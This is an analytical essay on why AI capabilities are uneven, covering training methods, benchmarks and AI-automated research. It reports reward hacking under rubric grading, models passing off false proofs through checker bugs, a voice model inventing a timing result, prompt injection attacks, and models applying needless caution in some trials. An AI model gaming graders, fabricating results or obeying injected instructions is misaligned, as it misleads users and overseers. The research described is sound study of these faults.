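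Fable 5.2 did a lot without help. Asked once for something impressive, it made a video entirely in code, with a twist at the end. Mollick then asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a knob, a joystick and a few light-up keys into a games console. He could find no public instructions for this. On its first try, the model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and read the controls, and wrote six working games suited to the device.

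Mollick also told the model to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter to tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. To produce the first issues, it read public agendas from 201 city and county governments. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had handed in the plan. The model estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick ended the trial before anyone could pay, so it did not test whether the model could run the business. He suspected the business would need a few hours of human work a week.

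The gaps appeared most clearly when Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He wanted it to be fun. The model did the research, design, writing and programming, covered all 35 major works on the reading list, and had other agents check the claims against the sources. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was a joyless 15-week course with tests. After he complained, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered without considering what Auden had said about them.

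The model fixed each fault within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it found none of them itself. The critic agents did not help, presumably because they were checking for inaccuracies and the site was accurate. A critic can check a floor plan against a client's measurements, but it has much less to check "fun" against. Mollick wonders whether the cause was a weakness of the model, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted. A human designer would also have needed some guidance, although a good one would probably have noticed that the first version was dull.

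Mollick still calls such a system "Jagged AGI", the name he suggested in 2025, but he thinks that simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main problem. The remaining faults are harder to describe and to find. Anyone can check a date, but only someone who cares about poetry will notice when an accurate reading of a poem misses the point. This evidence comes from one enthusiastic tester with early access, who chose the tasks himself and judged most of the results, so it doesn't show how common such faults are. The trial does suggest that even when a person contributes only a few remarks, they can make the difference between a poor result and a good one.

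### What distorts the record

Developers work hardest on weaknesses that everyone can see. One Useful Thing gives the example of mathematics, which improved rapidly once it became an obvious obstacle. A published test makes a weakness visible and gives companies a score to compete over, so the best-documented weaknesses are also the most likely to close. Progress on FrontierMath is therefore weak evidence about faults nobody measures, such as producing a dull website.

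Harnesses also distort scores. On MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra as passing 15.8% of the tasks through Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and 7.9% through ChatGPT. Sometimes a model fails at a task only because it lacks a tool. When a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run and stopped it after a few seconds, it gave a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the voice model had no way to start a timer, according to R&D World. Inventing a time instead of reporting that it had no timer was a separate fault, which adding a timer would hide but not fix.

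The choice of new tests biases the record in the opposite direction. Researchers replace a test with a harder one once every model passes it, because they can no longer use it to rank the models. By August 2026 the best agent completed 90.2% of the tasks in the original OSWorld, and Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). On OSWorld 2.0, Fable 5 earned only 66.1%, even with partial credit, because the tasks are harder and need roughly ten times as many steps. Someone who looks only at the newest tests will therefore find low scores every year, whether or not any particular weakness lasts.

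A fixed set of ordinary jobs is less open to this objection. The Remote Labor Index started with 550 projects and kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality, so projects were not selected for defeating AI. It keeps 230 of them private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. It is probably the fairest long-running test of paid work in this record, and its scores are among those that have risen fastest.

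## Why AI systems are uneven

AI became very good at research-level mathematics problems in little more than a year, while Anthropic's newest model still misjudges novelty, as its predecessors did. A jagged-capability world would last only if something kept producing such differences. Researchers have proposed several causes, each of which calls for a different remedy. A single weakness can have more than one cause.

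### Practice with an automatic check

The best-known explanation concerns the training that follows a model's initial training on text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a training program reinforces the attempts that earn a high reward. With verifiable rewards, another program computes the reward by checking the answer. This became a major stage of training in 2025, according to a review of the year by Andrej Karpathy that Willison (2025) quotes. It works roughly like this:

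1. The model receives a problem, such as a competition question with a known answer, and writes out a complete attempt.
2. A program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests instead, and for a formal proof, it runs a proof checker.
3. The training program compares the reward with the reward it expected on that problem.
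4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of better-than-expected attempts slightly more probable and those of worse ones slightly less probable.
5. The adjusted model makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

Habits such as breaking a problem into parts become more common because they appear more often in successful attempts, so nobody has to grade the individual steps.

The check takes very little compute, so a model can make a huge number of practice attempts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 problems. Each training run scored about 61,000 attempts in roughly three hours on one machine with eight graphics processors. At that speed, a million attempts would take about two days.

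In *Verifiability*, Karpathy argues that the jagged frontier arises because some tasks are easier to verify than others. AI automates what people can verify, he writes, whereas traditional software automates what they can specify. For a model to practise a task well, the task must be resettable, so that a new attempt can begin; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable by an automated process. AI improves rapidly at such tasks and may overtake the best experts. On other tasks, it has to rely on imitating people or on skills that happen to carry over from other training.

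Business strategy meets none of the three requirements. A retailer that opens shops in a new country learns the result years later, cannot go back and try a different plan, and may never know whether the plan or the exchange rate was responsible. Toner adds an everyday example, arranging summer camps for several children. This is not intellectually difficult, but a program would struggle to score the result, which depends on reviews, dates and where the children's friends are going.

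### The cost of specifying a task

Writing down exactly what counts as success could make more work checkable, but Jay Kruer argues in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that this can take more effort than doing the work. A loose specification invites reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. Writing a rigorous one takes someone who knows both the field and how to write specifications, and few people do. Kruer estimates from anecdotal evidence that a typical computer-chip project has about three engineers writing specifications and testing the design for every one who designs, and he says five to one is not unheard of.

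The title refers to a much-publicised AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Kruer considers pure mathematics the best possible case for AI, because a theorem's statement is already an exact specification that mathematicians have examined for decades. The proof-checking program Lean can then verify the answer, though even Lean has had bugs that let models pass off false proofs as valid.

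The chip example shows that checking can cost more than designing, but chipmakers check so much because a fault in a finished chip is extremely expensive. Most work needs less checking. In training, developers can also spread the cost, since they can use one set of tests to grade millions of attempts and every customer benefits from the resulting model. Kruer's argument is strongest for work that is different each time and for work where people learn what they want only after seeing a first version. For example, Mollick did not specify that the Auden website should avoid tests, because he hadn't imagined that it would have any.

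The main alternative to a specification is human review, which is slow and fallible. Kruer cites the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, which got past the people responsible for the code.

### Grading against written criteria

A less demanding approach is to write a list of criteria for each task and have a language model judge whether an answer meets them. The reward is then:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

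Suppose the criteria for a question about chest pain are that the answer recommends calling an ambulance (weight 5), names two other warning signs (weight 3) and is easy to follow (weight 2). An answer that meets the first and third criteria but not the second scores 0.7. This scoring method doesn't require an exact definition of a good answer, and it can extend reinforcement learning to medicine, science and other fields where there is no single correct answer to compare against.

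*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this training method works. The researchers trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading models check the answers. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader had just begun to count as met and calculated how often all three checking models disagreed with the grader. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, because the model was increasingly learning to give answers that the grader wrongly accepted. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

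The graders' most common mistake, about a third of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. They also credited claims the answer never made, or accepted a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point.

A better grader solved only part of the problem. Even after the model trained with the strong grader, judges who used the criteria preferred its new answers, while judges who assessed overall quality without the criteria preferred its answers from before training. The new answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The criteria rewarded including things and contained too little about what to leave out. This supports a modest version of Kruer's argument, because someone still has to anticipate what matters. However, the main experiments used a model far smaller than commercial ones, and the judges were AI models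 whose verdicts can be wrong.

Researchers are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also finds that models exploit written criteria, and proposes a one-line change to the reward that makes simple tricks less effective. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to learn a reward from expert writing instead of a list of criteria. Rumours in 2025 suggested that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" for every kind of task, but The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported in 2026 that nothing concrete had appeared.

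### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

The lack of a check on some work would hardly matter if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over fully to it. Those skills do carry over to other checkable tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training on 1,700 expert-built programming tasks raised a model's scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. Some of these benchmarks used unfamiliar harnesses or much longer tasks, so the gains are evidence against the strictest form of Kruer's claim that models generalise well only to tasks very similar to those they trained on. However, the largest gain was only four more tasks out of 20, and all the training was in programming.

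Yin and colleagues studied transfer to open-ended conversation, where answers are not simply right or wrong. They trained copies of the same small model on equal numbers of prompts. One copy was trained on mathematics, with an automatic check of its answers. Another was trained on conversation, and a reward model, a separate model that has learned from human preferences, scored its replies. A third was trained on both, with the reward model scoring everything.

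| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half of each, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |

Practising mathematics improved the model's conversation considerably, but only 45% as much as practising conversation did on one test and 71% as much on the other. A model from other researchers was trained with its answers checked on 46 times as many prompts, but it scored about the same in conversation as the model that had practised only mathematics.

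The results also count against a strict reading of Karpathy's claim. Training on conversation, which has no correct answers, improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Automatic checks gave a clear advantage only on the hardest competition problems, and it was a small one.

These were single replies from small models, and another AI model judged the conversations. A conversation is also much easier to reward than a business strategy, because a person can compare two replies in a minute and supply the preferences that a reward model needs, but nobody can compare two ten-year plans that way. For work like business strategy, this cause of unevenness would disappear only if graders became about as dependable as software tests, or if skills carried over much more completely than they did here.

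### Memory and learning on the job

A payroll clerk who discovers in March that one department always reports overtime late will allow for it in April. A language model normally won't, because ordinary use does not change its parameters. What it learns during a task stays in its context window (the text it can take in at once) and is lost afterwards unless the harness saves it. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the 2025 AGI profile.

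Lack of memory would make AI uneven even if the results of every task could be checked perfectly. A competition problem includes everything needed to solve it, so a model that starts fresh each time is at no disadvantage. The same model would be at a disadvantage in managing a supplier for two years, because that work depends on information that builds up gradually.

Research on continual learning aims to let a model keep learning after its release without losing what it already knows. It faces several difficulties:

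- **Forgetting.** New training changes the same parameters that store old skills, so it can damage them. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.
- **Too few examples.** Yin and colleagues' model needed about 1,000 practice problems to make most of its gains in mathematics. A clerk needs to hear about the late overtime only once.
- **Poor feedback.** A workplace rarely gives a clear reward after each action, so the lack of an automatic check is a problem here too.
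- **Changing behaviour.** A model that learns every day gradually becomes different from the one its developer tested, and a malicious customer could teach it something harmful.

The Government Office for Science thought it plausible, in Slow Burn, that the problem would remain unsolved in 2030.

Models may not need to learn in this sense, because an agent that kept good notes and consulted them at the right moment might do most jobs well enough. Organisations already depend on files and handbooks, partly because employees leave. This is a serious objection, but an agent has to recognise what is worth writing down, and some skills, such as sensing when a supplier is bluffing, are hard to put into notes. The failures on OSWorld 2.0 also suggest that storing information is only part of the difficulty, since agents there lost track of changes during a single task.

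### Unwritten context, opponents and physical work

Some causes of unevenness lie mostly in the workplace. Toner asks how easily someone could put everything relevant to a job into a context window. Software is close to ideal, because a program is already text. She contrasts it with the work of a colleague who manages their research centre's finances almost full-time and deals with several Georgetown University websites. The guidance is spread over various documents, some out of date. The colleague has to know whom to ask, who can approve an exception, and whether to reach each person by email, phone or chat, and must stay on good terms with them so that they will help.

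Toner thinks this would be very hard to convey to an AI model, though she does not consider it the peak of human intellect. A system built to do it for Georgetown would probably be of little use elsewhere, so developers could not spread the cost over many customers.

A new human administrator would lack this knowledge too. She would acquire it by asking colleagues, making mistakes and remembering the answers, so much of this difficulty is the memory problem again. The university could also remove part of it by deleting the outdated documents and putting everything on one website. Employers can therefore reduce the problem of unwritten context without better AI, although many have had good reasons to organize their documents for decades and have not done so.

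Hostile settings are harder to fix in this way. Toner points to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and an agent follows them as if its user had written them. She said in October 2025 that models were becoming somewhat harder to manipulate, but that a determined person could still do it. Attackers also make any unevenness more damaging, because they search for a weak point and then use it repeatedly. A model that fails on one message in 100,000 may therefore be excellent for a scientist but unsafe for a bank. Removing this cause of unevenness would require models to perform much better in their worst cases.

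The last item on Toner's list is physical work, which she thinks matters in many jobs that look purely mental. An event planner can do most of the work online but will probably do it worse without walking through the venue or knowing the caterers. Automated laboratories can already mix certain compounds and measure their properties, but Toner's husband, a chemist, also builds parts that don't quite work, finds out why and builds others. A senior colleague could advise him by video call, which would count as remote work, but the advice would draw on decades of handling equipment.

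A reader of the published talk commented that teaching an electronics laboratory over Zoom during the pandemic had been nearly impossible. This supports Toner's point, but it also suggests that part of the disadvantage comes from working through a screen, which would affect a person too. Cameras, robots and a human assistant in the room could reduce that part of the disadvantage. A separate and harder question is whether AI could learn the experienced chemist's judgement from text and video alone.

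### Surface cues and hidden requirements

Models can also fail when they have all the information they need, because a conspicuous detail outweighs an unstated requirement. The Yale Review describes an older example, a 2018 network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one.

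The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away began as a social media post in February 2026. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the question on seven models whose parameters are public, so they could calculate the exact probability of each answer. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and asked the same about a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close.

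The car has to be at the car wash, so a model that applied this requirement would choose driving at every distance. None of the seven behaved that way. Their preference for walking faded with distance in much the same pattern for both trips, and the car wash merely shifted it by a roughly constant amount:

preference for walking to the car wash ≈ preference for walking to the coffee shop − constant

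The hidden requirement should have settled the question, but it counted as only one consideration among others. Six models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose driving, but it had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so its correct answer is poor evidence that it took the requirement into account.

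To test how widespread this is, Li and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 100 pairs of everyday questions that differ by a word or two. Changing a couch to a lamp, for instance, removes the hidden requirement and reverses the sensible answer. All ten models applied requirements that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. They chose the cautious option unnecessarily in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for people. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a real requirement but applied an absent one 18% of the time, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that included only questions with real requirements.

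The strongest models now notice most hidden requirements, except the car-wash type, where an object has to be at the destination. The average model chose driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

When AI models fail a task, they often have the relevant knowledge. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, gave 12 models requests with an impossible premise, such as refuelling an electric car at a petrol station, along with numbers that invited a calculation. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers had kept questions that made a strong model fail, so this result does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, recognised the problem but still went along with the request on 44% of the questions. Models that had failed could often state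 the underlying fact when asked about it without the surrounding task.

If the knowledge is there, better instructions might bring it out. Wu and colleagues report that instructions alone removed much of the problem. Li and colleagues found almost no benefit from theirs, with only one of 12 planned comparisons showing a clear improvement, and a small one. The difference may come from the tests. Every question in Wu and colleagues' set contains a trap, so a model that began treating every question as a trap would score better on it. The paired questions would expose that behavior.

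Instructions can also stop working in a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a structured prompt that led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car-wash question correctly 100 times out of 100. The same prompt succeeded in at most 6 of 20 trials when it was placed inside the longer instructions of a commercial application.

### A model that can solve only hard puzzles

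*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses the 15 puzzle to show how training data alone can produce a jagged boundary in a model's abilities. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square, and the player slides tiles until they are in order. Bhatia generated a million random starting positions, solved each with an ordinary program, and trained a small language model to predict the next move, just as larger ones learn to predict the next word.

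The model solved 99.9% of new random sliding-tile puzzles. There are more than ten trillion possible positions, so it could not have memorised the answers. But when Bhatia gave it a puzzle that needed only one move, it made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

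Random positions are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random training examples would probably include none. A person finds a one-move puzzle easier than a 50-move puzzle because it needs less of the same skill. But how hard a puzzle was for the model depended on how closely it resembled the training data, and puzzles only a few moves from the solution resembled that data least.

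Something similar may explain the car wash error. Text about whether to walk or drive usually treats distance as decisive, and questions where the car itself needs attention are presumably rare. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues measured the models' behaviour and make no claim about its cause.

Adding easy puzzles to the training data would probably fix this problem. With a general model, however, it is hard to know which examples are missing, because nobody can list every situation in advance. The alternative is a model that generalises as people do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers poor generalisation a fundamental problem, and The Yale Review quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Bhatia's model is weak evidence about how far that applies to the largest systems, which are trained on vastly more varied data and with rewards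 as well as examples to imitate.

### Limited training effort

A model's abilities also depend on what its developers choose to train for. GPT-4's improvement at chess may have come from OpenAI adding many more chess games to its training data, according to MarketNews's summary of an interview with Karpathy. The summary gives a rough formula in which a model's strength at a task depends on verifiability multiplied by training attention, data coverage and economic value. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the formula implies that a model may still lag at a perfectly checkable task if no company works on it.

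Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to prove that limited effort forces a trade-off between abilities. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. Let B be the total size of these steps, Wᵢ the part of B that goes towards ability i, and Gᵢ the resulting improvement in that ability. The parts Wᵢ add up to B. Apart from small error terms, the theorem states:

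- total improvement: G₁ + G₂ + … ≤ βB
- improvement in each ability: Gᵢ ≥ αWᵢ

Here α and β are the least and the most improvement one unit of effort can produce. If developers devote more of a fixed B to one ability, less remains for the others, so the theorem guarantees a smaller average improvement for them.

The theorem assumes that abilities change smoothly as the parameters change, that no training step makes any ability worse, and that improvement per unit of effort stays between α and β. Shu and Wei define an ability's share of the effort as its share of the progress at each step. The third assumption therefore means that total progress per unit of effort stays within fixed limits, and the trade-off follows almost directly from the definitions.

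An ability's guaranteed minimum improvement can fall while its actual improvement rises. Suppose 100 units of effort are split equally between mathematics and planning, each unit produces one point of progress, and both abilities improve by 50 points. Developers then shift to 70 units for mathematics and 30 for planning. If mathematics teaches reasoning useful for planning, each unit might now produce 1.8 points in total. Planning would improve by 54 points, although its guaranteed minimum had dropped from 50 to 30. Shu and Wei say that the trade-off holds only without such synergy.

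In practice, training one ability can help or harm another. Shu and Wei measure this interaction by comparing the parameter changes that would improve each ability. Training one ability helps the other if these changes point in similar directions and harms it if they point in opposite directions. Harmful interactions violate the assumption that no step makes anything worse, and researchers have observed them when training models on several tasks at once.

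Yin and colleagues' results suggest that the trade-off can be very small. When the reward model scored both mathematics and conversation, replacing half of the mathematics prompts with conversation lowered the MATH500 score by 0.2 points and raised one conversation score by almost 20. A trade-off appeared when an automatic check scored the mathematics half, which raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points but lowered the score on the same conversation test by 7.5 points. Shu and Wei report no experiments of their own. They acknowledge that a model's behaviour can be divided into abilities in more than one way, so any measurement of W would depend on the chosen list.

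A simpler part of the analysis is more convincing. If long-term planning is a tiny part of what training rewards, and the rest of training does little to improve it, planning will improve slowly no matter how large the model becomes. An additional reward aimed directly at planning would help, if someone can devise one.

Expert labour may be scarcer than computing power, because experts have to build the tasks that AI systems practise on. Companies can direct those experts to any weakness that becomes valuable enough to fix, so limited effort better explains why some weaknesses have not been fixed yet than why any particular one should last. The total work required depends on how much practising one skill improves others. If each of the 14,000 or so skills in the European catalogue needed its own 1,700 expert-built tasks, developers would have to commission about 24 million tasks. If practising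 one skill improved a hundred others enough that they needed no tasks of their own, developers would need about 240,000.

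## Whether the unevenness could last for decades

Every cause of unevenness has a possible remedy, and developers are working on most of them. Anyone who expects a jagged-capability world therefore has to explain why these remedies would fail or arrive very late. The argument for persistence has four premises:

1. Open-ended work requires at least one ability that the methods behind AI's progress in mathematics and programming cannot produce.
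2. AI that is superhuman at mathematics and programming cannot produce it either, even by doing AI research itself.
3. More money and more human researchers do not help enough.
4. Society adapts to the weakness, so people put less effort into removing it.

Twenty years is a long time for a weakness to last while researchers try to fix it. If they had a 5% chance of fixing it each year, it would have a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. At 10% a year, the chance of it lasting that long would be 12%, and at 20% a year, about 1%.

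### An ability that stays out of reach

The gaps most likely to be permanent are in learning on the job, judging what is new or worthwhile, and avoiding rare but serious failures. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "a structural property of current architectures and scaling paradigms". They cite research in which large models showed abilities that nobody could have predicted from smaller ones, though they note that other researchers attribute this to how the tests were scored. They also cite work from 2013 that found blind spots in neural networks. This evidence suggests that present methods produce uneven systems, but it doesn't identify any ability that those methods can never produce, and it has no bearing on methods that nobody has invented yet.

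One Useful Thing describes the writer Tomas Pueyo's objection to the idea of lasting jaggedness. He argues that human ability is more or less fixed, while AI's keeps growing. AI may always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but the gap will stop mattering once AI runs the machine better than any person.

Pueyo is right that only the capability floor matters here. Whether AI's floor passes the human level within decades depends on how fast it rises. If a system's weakest ability is at 20% of the human level and improves by 15% a year, it will pass the human level in less than 12 years. At 5% a year it will do so in 33 years, and without improvement it never will. In the 2025 AGI profile, long-term memory storage did not improve between GPT-4 and GPT-5, although the two models were released only about two and a half years apart.

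Mollick replies to Pueyo that AI might become extremely capable without ever being able to do everything people do, because a problem like memory could turn out harder than researchers expect. He illustrates this with drawings by Colin Fraser in which AI far exceeds people in some areas and falls short of them in others. Mollick calls the drawings conceptual, so they show only that the outcome is conceivable.

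He also points to obstacles unrelated to AI's ability. Even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, clinical trials would still have to recruit and monitor patients, and the US drug regulator would still require human reviewers. These obstacles are a good reason to expect slow change in medicine, but they would apply equally to a flawless AI. A society that kept people involved only for such reasons would resemble the Government Office for Science's Augmented Growth scenario more than a jagged-capability world.

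### Reverse salients and the limits of money

Mollick uses Hughes's idea of the reverse salient, the component that holds back the rest of a system, to explain why a weakness can look permanent shortly before it disappears. Companies concentrate on that component, and fixing it can bring a sudden improvement, as better image generation did for AI-made slides. This counts against the premise that money and effort won't help, because companies put more effort into fixing a weakness the more harm it does.

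But working on a problem within the existing technology doesn't always solve it. In Hughes's history of electric power, the reverse salient was that early direct-current systems could not economically send power very far. Engineers overcame it mainly by developing a rival system, alternating current. If models can't learn on the job without a similar change of design, years of improvements to existing models might achieve little, and nobody could predict when the new design would arrive.

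A better reason to doubt that money will be enough is that spending can't keep growing at its present rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Ten more years of fourfold growth would multiply it by about a million. Power, capital or the size of the economy would probably limit it well before then. Local opposition already led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A weakness that remains after rapid growth ends could therefore last much longer than the record of the past few years suggests.

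### Self-driving cars

Toner would like more debate between people who have watched AI overcome one barrier after another and people with long experience of hard practical work. Both groups could cite self-driving cars, the clearest earlier case of a rich industry trying to make a machine reliable enough to run without supervision.

In 2004, DARPA, a US military research agency, held a desert race for self-driving vehicles, and none finished. Five finished the next race a year later. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025. Waymo reported about 400,000 a week across six US metropolitan areas in February 2026.

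Self-driving cars took about 15 years to go from finishing a race to carrying the public without a driver. Ordinary driving was the easier part, and much of the remaining work concerned situations that are individually rare but collectively common. A similar delay for AI agents would give professions and laws time to adapt to the agents' weaknesses, but it would be shorter than several decades. Even after more than 20 years, people still do nearly all the driving, because a service that works in one city has to expand to others.

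Waymo also made the problem easier by limiting the job. Its cars operate in areas the company has mapped, they can stop when something goes wrong, and remote staff can give guidance when the software can't determine what to do. Employers can limit an agent's job in the same way, for example by letting a payroll agent handle only standard contracts. This makes the task less open-ended, but it doesn't remove the agent's weakness at open-ended work.

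The comparison with self-driving cars may exaggerate how long general agents will take to become reliable. Mistakes on the road can kill, and test cars have to drive on real streets, whereas thousands of copies of a software agent can practise at once. On the other hand, driving has a fairly clear definition of success, which many office jobs lack.

### AI research done by AI

The most serious challenge to the scenario is that AI may soon do the research needed to remove its own weaknesses. Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "collaborates" level, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At the next level, "leads", it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a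 person supervises.

In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and led or collaborated on more than 90%. It was not fully autonomous in any area. Anthropic rated its own work, with help from its own models, so the index is not independent evidence. The word "led" also sounds stronger than its definition, under which a person still supervises.

Anthropic has told investors that each version of Claude helps build the next and continuously speeds up development. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company reported in its filing for a stock-market listing that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to September 2026 as in 2024. But the company has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

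Part of the explanation is probably that people still have to direct and check the work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review by people has become the constraint, and that the company sees this as an example of Amdahl's law. This law gives the overall gain when only part of a process becomes faster:

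overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

Here f is the share of the original time taken by that part, and s is how many times as fast it becomes. If writing code took 80% of a project's time and became 45 times as fast, the whole project would be only 4.6 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the project could be at most five times as fast.

### When would progress feed on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, calculated how much AI would have to help researchers for progress to keep accelerating without any more staff or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It requires:

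return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The economists set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of training methods have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On this index, making training methods about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

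To estimate the actual effect, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

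But 9% is an average, and they expect the effect to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the effect would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The calculation is too rough to settle whether an acceleration is close. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) considers ways an acceleration could fizzle out, finds overwhelming evidence for none of them, and concludes that it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

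A weakness could also disappear without any such acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. Above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. Progress can still be rapid below 1 if something else drives it, as growing budgets have done until now. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that the most extreme kind of runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply, because the time each cycle takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. That is a reason to doubt an explosion, but a weakness could still be removed over ten years without one.

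### Faster progress in only some abilities

Automated research could even make AI more uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. Only the narrow ones have to improve for AI to speed up its own development. This acceleration might extend to mathematics, programming and other work that is easy to check, and they write that the progress would be "exceptionally jagged". They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than one in broad abilities.

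AI's research skills are themselves uneven. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must use a published paper's code and data to reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test 15 months later. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems.

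If AI can improve only part of the process of developing AI, progress may come in spurts. Suppose training a model costs $100 million, split equally between two necessary steps, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper reduces the total to $55 million. Making it free would save only another $5 million, so any further large savings would have to wait until someone improves the other step.

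Computing power could be another limit, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and the final training of models used 10%. Without spare chips for experiments, a million automated researchers might achieve little more than a thousand would. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for such a limit in data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. The later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describes these findings as inconclusive.

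Still, a narrow researcher might find something that improves broad abilities. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from very few examples and updates a model while people use it, which would provide much of what a model needs to learn on the job. An automated researcher could look for such an algorithm in the usual way, because a program can measure how many examples a model needs. Good taste in research questions is harder for a program to measure, so automated research seems more likely to fix the memory weakness than the weakness in judgement.

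### Whether the pressure would fall

Fixing a weakness is less urgent once people can work around it, and a business can do very well with AI that needs supervision. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, although Claude still needed people to direct it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks it is on a path where people still set the direction while a firm of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Many firms might be content with that and not push for more independent AI.

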